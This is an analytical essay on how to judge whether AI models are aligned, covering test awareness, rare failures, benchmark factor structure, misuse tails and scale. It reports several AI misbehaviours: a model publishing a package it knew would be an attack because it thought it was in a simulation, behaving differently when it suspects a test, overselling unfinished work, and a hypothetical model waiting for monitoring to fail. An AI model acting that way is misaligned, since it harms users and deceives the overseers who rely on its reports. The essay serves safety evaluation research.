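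Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, whereas models rarely voice such suspicions in ordinary chat traffic.

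If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, only the other 4% of cases show how it behaves when it has no such suspicion. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, that would be 40. Even if the model misbehaved in none of those 40, its true rate of misbehavior when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as about 7%. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it might have behaved the same way without the thought. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to distrust a low measured rate of misbehavior, but it isn't evidence that the rate in real use is high.

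Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one of the real incidents, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account that the model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that causes harm because it thinks the harm isn't real may look worse in obvious tests than in use, but it may be dangerous whenever it mistakes real systems for a test.

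### When one failure leads to others

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The incidents had a common cause, so it would be misleading to treat them as four independent draws from 481 million transcripts. The next misconfiguration might produce no incidents or several dozen.

One failure can also cause others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model can start out with largely benign motives and acquire dangerous ones while in use. For example, a model might rarely adopt a misaligned goal, perhaps only when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real task. A copy that does might then influence other copies, intentionally or not, through the code and other text they share.

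Redwood considers change during use the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to human control in the near future. A model that is deceptive from the start has to hide this throughout training and testing, but a model that changes during use isn't yet hostile when it is tested, and the tests may not include the situation that triggers the change.

A milder version has already happened. For a time, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research describes this as a trait that spread during deployment.

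The usual arithmetic for independent trials can't describe such a process. Suppose one copy goes wrong spontaneously in every 10 million tasks, and each affected copy passes the problem to R others on average before somebody stops it. If R is below 1, each original case leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − R)

cases, including itself. That is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until people intervene or there are no more copies to affect. Tests that start each conversation afresh can at best measure the rate of original cases. They provide no estimate of R, which depends on how the copies are connected and how quickly people respond.

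One could reply that earlier models have worked together without anything like this happening. Redwood thinks this is somewhat reasonable evidence when the next deployment resembles the earlier ones, but weaker when the next model is more capable. One could also reply that a copy won't know when an attempt would succeed, so people would probably catch some early failures. Redwood answers that a misaligned copy with no good opportunity might not try at all. Copies would then mostly make attempts where they are most likely to work, which also weakens the argument that repeated attempts will expose a misaligned model.

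Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) discussed this kind of spread. Redwood largely agreed with the analysis and with the conclusion that spread was still quite unlikely, but objected that Anthropic's overall risk assessment didn't refer to it. The main reassurance was again a limited capability, since the model wasn't good enough at planning and acting unnoticed over long periods. Redwood expects that reassurance to disappear soon.

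### Lessons from software and nuclear safety

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began to rely on software in aircraft and power stations. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) argued that testing can't show that software meets the extremely low failure rates that the most critical systems require.

They considered a program that has run for T hours without failing, and an observer who began with no view about its failure rate. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

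T / (T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To be even moderately confident that it can run for a billion hours without failing, testers would have to run it for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once saves time, but together the copies must still run for that many hours under realistic conditions.

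The same formula can apply to tasks. After 10 million tasks without a catastrophe, a model would have a 50% chance of getting through another 10 million and about a 1% chance of getting through another billion. These odds seem too pessimistic for most software, because people usually have other reasons to expect it to work. But most of the confidence then comes from those other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined several, including good engineering practice and the record of similar products, and concluded that even together they couldn't justify the additional confidence needed.

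They also rejected the idea of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Experiments had shown that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

Nuclear engineers reduce the problem by limiting how much they depend on any one component. They may require an emergency shutdown system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that claim, which is a feasible number to run. A second system that works on a different principle can add protection, but engineers have to justify any assumption that the two fail independently. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of defense, backup systems and continuous auditing of the assumptions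 behind a safety case.

AI developers can copy some of this by limiting what a model can reach and making sure that no single action is irreversible. Such limits are easier to test than the model's motives. But unlike a reactor, a misaligned model might look for weaknesses in the systems meant to stop it.

### The case for worst-case norms, and the problem of missing numbers

In a July 2026 paper, Navaie argues that alignment research needs stricter standards of evidence than the rest of AI research. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and one good demonstration may be enough, but alignment researchers need to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure. For them, the 0.1% of cases that a model fails are more informative than the 99.9% that it passes, because a claim of safety has to rule out those failures.

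On this view, the evidence for a claim should become stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false, and outsiders should be able to check it. Outside checking may be the harder requirement to meet. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their remaining uncertainty and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only Navaie coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%.

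Navaie doesn't propose a numerical limit on risk. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is only an analogy, because alignment lacks aviation's accident statistics, well-defined ways of failing and fairly stable conditions.

A rule about the tail that includes no numbers can justify almost any decision. Someone who wants to stop a release can always describe a worse outcome, as in Pascal's mugging, while someone who wants to go ahead can call the risk low and the evidence proportionate. If "low" means 1 in 100 to one expert and 1 in 100,000 to another, they can sign the same conclusion even though their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. A rule based only on the worst case also leaves out what people lose by waiting.

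Navaie's partial answer is that the proposed norms govern how researchers document and check claims but don't certify any system as safe. Clinical trials can't cover every patient either, but they make claims about medicines easier to challenge. Better records would help someone who disagreed with Anthropic or METR find the step they disputed, but wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

Rough numbers could help with that if they come with ranges and reasons. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of catastrophe from a model at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and says in advance that it won't release a model if the upper figure exceeds 1 in 500. Critics can dispute the estimate or the limit, and can see whether the developer later changes the limit. The numbers would still be judgments, and a developer could choose them to reach the answer it wants, but this would be easier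 to detect than if it had only called the risk "low".

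## Whether one verdict of aligned or not aligned makes sense

People often use the single word "aligned" to cover a model's everyday mistakes, its resistance to attackers and its chance of causing a catastrophe. That would be reasonable if a model that did well on one of these nearly always did well on the others. Several studies give some idea of how far this is true by comparing models' scores on different kinds of good behavior.

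### A general factor of good behavior

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios that put them under pressure through, for example, conflicting instructions or a persistent user. The scenarios covered 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 (exactly the problem behavior) to 5 (handled perfectly).

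Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others. A single score per model, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, accounted for 60.2% of the variance across the 37 behaviors. A second score added only 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare this pattern to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

A behavior's *loading* is its correlation with the general factor. The highest was 0.963, for avoiding strategic deception. The lowest positive loading was 0.232, for sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, so the factor had little variation to explain.

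Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest in one place that better-behaved models try less to preserve themselves, but in another that general alignment training may not help with self-preservation. With only 24 models, a loading this small could easily be due to chance, so it gives little support to either reading.

The general factor may partly reflect something other than alignment. Among the 19 models with a published capability score, the correlation between capability and the general factor was 0.72, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in the factor among them. Developers may also train for all these behaviors at once, which would make the scores rise together even if nothing inside the models linked them. A judge biased toward one model's style could also raise all of that model's scores. In a check on 50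 scenarios, the judge's scores were close to people's, but the judge and the people seldom agreed on which specific failures had occurred.

In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134 models' results on eight public safety benchmarks and found less evidence for a single underlying factor. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that merely looked harmful.

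The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found one dominant factor, but it measured only whether models refuse harmful requests on different topics. Tests that reward true statements or helpful answers can show differences that refusal tests can't.

All three studies compare models' typical behavior. Even a perfect general factor would show only that a model's averages are correlated with one another, not whether a model with a good average also has a safe tail.

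### Whether the tail follows the average

*SHARP*, the benchmark for social harms, provides a direct comparison of averages and tails. It gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. If h₁ to h₄ are the four ratings, the harm score for the response is

L = −Σ log(1 − hᵢ)

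A single rating of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.7, and one of 0.9 gives 2.3, so one very bad rating is enough to produce a high score. The benchmark reports each model's mean score and its average over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

The rankings by mean and by tail average are nearly identical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a worse tail average (3.78 against 3.50), and the other nine models rank the same on both measures. The difference in means is well within sampling error, so this swap may be due to chance.

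The paper makes its results sound more dramatic than they are. According to its abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. But among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest tail difference in its results is about 13%. The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a reversed decision, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

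This agreement is weak evidence that averages predict rare catastrophes. The worst 5% of prompts contribute between a fifth and a half of each model's mean, so the two measures partly count the same failures. The worst one in 20 prompts is also a far less extreme tail than the worst one in 10 million. And the prompts came from a fixed list, with no attacker looking for a weakness.

Differences between prompts also explained more of the variation in harm scores (25.8%) than differences between models did (13.9%). A model's apparent character in such a test therefore depends in large part on what the testers asked.

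### Why correlated scores don't add up to a pass

A correlation between two measures shows whether models' scores on them rise and fall together, not whether the scores are low enough to meet a threshold. Suppose three models have 1, 2 and 3 everyday failures per 100,000 responses, and attackers succeed against them 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. The two measures are perfectly correlated, but if the limit for attacks is 10%, all three models exceed it, including the one that does best on both measures.

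Petrova and Burden's results show a milder version of this. Robustness to attack was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which ranked first overall, scored 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness. It also scored below 4 in about 10% of all scenarios.

The correlations between behaviors were also imperfect, averaging 0.54 across pairs of the 37 behaviors. If scores follow a bell curve, a model in the top half on one behavior still has about a one in three chance of being in the bottom half on another.

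A general factor is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, and perhaps for predicting how a model will do on a new test, but it can't replace the separate limits. There are at least five ways to turn separate measurements into a verdict, or to manage without one, and they give different answers for the three invented models. Model A makes ordinary errors at the same rate everywhere, Model B fails when somebody uses a known trick, and Model C very rarely commits an irreversible act that no attacker can trigger. Nothing A or B does is irreversible.

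### One score for expected harm

An evaluator could multiply each failure's probability by the harm it does, add the results, and call a model aligned if the total is low enough. This puts all three threats on one scale. It also lets a developer see where an hour of safety work would do the most good, which separate scores can't do.

The verdict then depends on the weights. C becomes the worst of the three models once its irreversible act counts as more than about 9,990 ordinary errors. Suppose one expert thinks the act is as bad as 10,000 errors and another thinks it is as bad as 10 billion. C's expected harm per response is then 0.001 by the first estimate and 1,000 by the second, so almost any limit on total harm would fall between the two.

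A single score also lets improvements in one area offset risks in another. If the irreversible act counts as 10,000 errors, a developer could halve Model A's error rate, add one such act per 20 million responses, and keep the same score. Defenders of expected harm would reply that this only shows the weight of 10,000 is too low. They may be right, but with a much higher weight, the score would depend almost entirely on the probability of the irreversible act, which is the hardest to measure.

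Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that any combined score involves a choice about what to value. Even a plain average of safety benchmarks does, since it rewards a model for refusing more requests indiscriminately and counts a behavior twice if two benchmarks test it. *SHARP* explicitly gives 65% of the weight in its bias rating to how severe the bias is and 35% to how many groups it affects, and says other people could reasonably choose differently.

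### A pass on every threat

One could call a model aligned only if it stays within a separate limit for each threat, just as a car with bad brakes fails inspection however good its headlights are. This is the most natural way to turn the matching thesis into a single verdict, and it doesn't require deciding how many rude remarks are as bad as one catastrophe.

With some invented limits, the three models do as follows:

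| Threat and limit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures: at most 1 in 10,000 responses | 1 in 1,000 (fail) | 1.5 in 100,000 (pass) | 1.1 in a million (pass) |
| Misuse: at most a 1% chance of success in 100 attempts | 9.5% (fail) | Almost 100% (fail) | 0.01% (pass) |
| Irreversible acts: at most 1 in a billion responses | None (pass) | None (pass) | 1 in 10 million (fail) |

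All three models are "not aligned" by the stated rule, but that verdict doesn't show how they differ, which a customer or regulator would want to know. A would annoy its users, B would help criminals, and C would seem excellent until it did something terrible.

Each additional limit can only reduce the number of models that count as aligned. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 limits, and the results are independent, it has a 36% chance of meeting them all. A general factor would raise that figure, because the same models would tend to meet every limit. But an evaluator who wanted a harsh verdict could still get one by adding limits.

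A small change in the limit can also change which models pass. *SHARP* suggests accepting only models whose tail average is below a chosen tolerance. In its results, two of the 11 models would pass with a tolerance of 3.6, and five with a tolerance of 3.9. The difference between those tolerances is smaller than the sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-235B, one of the five, runs from 3.3 to 4.7. The paper therefore recommends sorting models into broad tiers instead of relying on exact ranks.

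Many results would be neither a pass nor a fail. Confirming the last limit in the table by testing alone would take about three billion independent responses without an irreversible act, so an evaluator who has run a million clean tests of C doesn't know whether it passes. The rule therefore needs a third result, "not shown", which may be the most common result for the most serious threat.

### A verdict with its conditions attached

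Another option is to give verdicts that name a threat, a number of attempts and a scale of use. "An attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding" is true of C and false of A and B. "The chance of an irreversible act in 10,000 uses is below 1%" is true of all three.

These statements are specific enough that someone could prove them wrong. They also avoid a problem with simpler rankings, where the model that ranks as safer can change as attackers make more attempts or testers draw more samples. Two opposite rankings can both be right if each one states the number of attempts.

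News reports may drop the conditions attached to a verdict, for example by shortening a developer's careful statement about 100 attempts to "safe from attackers". Developers can also choose the conditions that suit their model. Three threats, four numbers of attempts and four scales of use would give 48 combinations, and almost any model would pass under some of them. Outsiders could prevent this by setting a few standard conditions before the tests begin, though they would have to update them as attackers improve and use grows.

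### A profile without a verdict

Evaluators could also publish all the measurements without a verdict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where benchmarks distinguish them. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and provide test materials for 28 propensities, or tendencies, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power. They prefer the word "propensity" to "alignment" because they find it more flexible and less loaded.

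For many tendencies, more isn't always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, $15. A reckless model picks the third and an overly cautious one picks the first. If θ is the strength of a tendency, and l and u are the lowest and highest levels that suit the task, they model the chance of success as proportional to

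σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a controls how steep it is. The first term is small if the tendency is too weak, and the second if it is too strong. The best level differs from task to task, so a single scale from "misaligned" to "aligned" can't represent such a tendency.

A profile also shows where measurements disagree, which a combined score would hide. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, but did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of its own conduct.

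A profile is enough to choose between two models on safety alone if one is at least as good as the other on every line and better on some. Anyone should then take that model, whatever their priorities. None of the three invented models meets this condition against another. A is better than B against attackers but makes more everyday errors, and C is better than both except for its irreversible act. Somebody still has to choose between them, and the profiles don't provide a way to do it. Readers without the time or training to weigh 28 numbers will probably look at the average.

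The measurements are also at an early stage. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions in the battery, each designed to separate two neighboring levels of a tendency. A second model judged which levels each question suited, and its judgments matched the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. Even accurate scores would describe only a model's general tendencies, so evaluators would still need to measure rare failures and behavior under determined attack separately.

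### What the model is trying to do

The answers so far treat alignment as a matter of how a model behaves. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined it by motive. An AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An aligned AI may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, because "aligned" doesn't mean "perfect". Christiano repeated this definition in a 2021 interview with Filan, calling it *intent alignment*.

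On this definition, failure rates can't determine whether a model is aligned. Suppose C commits its irreversible act because it misreads a rare server error while trying to help. It is then aligned, though dangerous. If C instead commits the same act in the same contexts because it has been waiting for the monitoring to fail, it is misaligned, even though every p(x) is the same.

Better information would probably stop the first version from making its mistake, but the second would use it to find more opportunities. Christiano chose a narrow definition partly because he expected the problem of motives to be more urgent than the others and to need different techniques.

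Resistance to misuse isn't part of alignment in this sense. If B's operator is a criminal, B is doing what its operator wants. If the operator is the developer, the criminal has tricked B into a mistake that an aligned model can also make. Excluding resistance to misuse keeps two engineering problems separate and agrees with Christiano's view that a model serving an attacker is a benign failure.

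But a model can then be fully aligned and still help cause a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of a very powerful AI seems to depend on the AI being fairly well aligned, since nobody could use it to set up a dictatorship if it didn't reliably do what they wanted. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they don't think reducing the risk of either misalignment or misuse must always increase the other. To limit the risk of misuse, they recommend robustness to attacks, methods that control what an AI can do, and above all good governance.

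A defender of intent alignment can accept all this, because the definition does not require aligned systems to be safe. But many people who hear that a model is aligned will assume it is safe.

Motives are also hard to establish. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and said it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls the difficulty of telling whether an AI is aligned "the assurance problem" and suggests that it may be much harder to solve than alignment itself. The essay also objects to treating alignment as all or nothing, because no AI has ever been perfectly aligned. It says the real question is how aligned is enough, and that nobody knows the answer.

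People disagree even about models they use every day. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe current models really try to do what they are supposed to do. The author disagrees, because models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. A model might do this because it can't judge its own work or because training has taught it to look successful. Only the second would show that it isn't really trying, and the work may look the same either way.

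### Catastrophic misuse

Under the matching thesis, evaluators of misuse that could cause a catastrophe should measure the worst case an attacker can reach and look at the extreme tail. Neither is enough by itself. Attackers can easily reach B's failures, but no catastrophe follows if they get only scam emails. C's act is severe enough, but no attacker can bring it about. An evaluator who looked only at what attackers can reach would worry too much about B, and one who looked only at severity would mistake C for a misuse risk.

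A better rule counts only responses severe enough to matter, then asks how likely the best available attack is to produce one. If s(o) is the severity of a response and τ is the level at which it could help to cause a catastrophe, the quantity to measure is

W(N, τ) = max over a in A of Pr[ at least one of N responses has s(o) ≥ τ ]

As before, A is the set of strategies available to the attackers. The limit on W should become stricter as τ rises. The calculation leaves out the tail of ordinary traffic because attackers choose their own contexts.

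Suppose one in 10,000 of B's failures in its crafted contexts contains working instructions for a weapon. B fails half the time in those contexts, so each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing the instructions. One attacker with 100 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of success. Because attackers can share what they find, N should count all their attempts. With 10,000 attempts in total, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%.

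Obtaining instructions is only one step toward a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that anyone who gets them will manage to use them, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.39%, still 39 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Attack tests can help estimate the chance that someone gets the instructions. The chance that they then manage to use them depends on materials, skill and policing, and on what they could have learned without the model. Evaluators need biologists, chemists and security experts to estimate that chance, and the experts' estimates may differ by more than any two models do.

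### Ten thousand uses and a billion

Suppose the rule is that the chance of an irreversible act during a deployment must be below 1%. C has a 0.1% chance of committing one in 10,000 uses, so it passes. Over a billion uses, the same model would be expected to commit about 100, so it fails. C passes for deployments of up to about 100,000 uses. To pass at a billion, it would have to commit such an act no more than about once in 100 billion uses.

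A model could stop being aligned because more people signed up for it. That seems odd, but other words depend on conditions in a similar way. A watch that is waterproof at 50 meters may leak at 200, even though the watch itself hasn't changed. Its seals can withstand a certain pressure, and whether it counts as waterproof depends on how deep someone plans to take it. When people don't mention a depth, they usually mean that the watch is waterproof in ordinary use, such as swimming.

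A medicine is a closer comparison than a watch, because a billion uses needn't put more pressure on each copy of a model the way deeper water does on a watch. If a medicine kills one patient in a million, a trial of 10,000 people will probably show no deaths, but about 1,000 people will die if a billion take it. Doctors may still call it safe, because each patient faces the same small risk and gets the benefit in return.

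Whether scale, meaning how widely a model is used, matters depends on who suffers the harm. If an error hurts only the person using the model, that person needs to know the error rate per use, not how many others use it. An irreversible catastrophe may hurt everyone, so the relevant figure is the total chance across all uses. A verdict about catastrophes therefore has to include scale, which can usually be left out of a verdict about everyday errors.

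The relevant number of uses is the model's total across all companies. If 10,000 companies each used C 100,000 times, each would have just under a 1% chance of an irreversible act and would pass, but together they would expect about 100 such acts.

A person who tells one lie in every 10 million statements is honest, and talking for longer doesn't make them dishonest. If "aligned" describes a motive, as Christiano proposed, it works like "honest" and shouldn't change with the number of users. If it means that a model is safe to rely on, it works more like "waterproof" and can depend on scale. People use "aligned" in both senses, which may be why it seems strange for the verdict to depend on scale.

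Wider use can also attract more attackers and bring unfamiliar tasks. This change in traffic may raise the model's traffic-weighted mean even though each p(x) stays the same.

Greater capability, like greater scale, can raise the total risk from a model even when it misbehaves less often. The LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as calling Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, while adding that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Anthropic's risk report explained that the model was much more capable than earlier ones and was used more autonomously. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the company's comparison with a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because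 a skilled guide can take them up harder mountains. If a new model fails a tenth as often but each failure does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm is ten times higher.

### Deciding whether to release a model

A developer must either release a model in a particular form or not, and waiting for more evidence means not releasing it for now. This may be why people also want a yes-or-no verdict on alignment. But a yes-or-no decision can depend on facts that are a matter of degree. A bank either approves a loan or doesn't, although the borrower's chance of repaying it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

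A release decision also depends on things outside the model. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, Anthropic made two different release decisions about one set of weights. If "aligned" meant "fit to release", changing the safeguards or the customers could change whether the same weights were aligned.

Whether to release a model also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a company already offers a model that makes two ordinary errors per 1,000 responses and is otherwise like A. Replacing it with A would halve those errors, even though A fails two of the limits in the table. Rejecting A as "not aligned" would leave users with the worse model. A model that refuses every request would pass all three limits, but there would be no reason to release it.

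This reasoning works for ordinary errors because the company can change its mind later. It is much less convincing for C, where one act may do permanent damage and an older model without that flaw is still available. A developer could approve C for 10,000 supervised uses, without giving it access to systems where it could commit the act, and then decide again.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer count uses, ban attackers or withdraw the model, and other people can remove its safeguards. A model that is acceptable for 10,000 supervised uses may be unacceptable as a download, because the developer has to assume far more uses and unlimited attempts by attackers.
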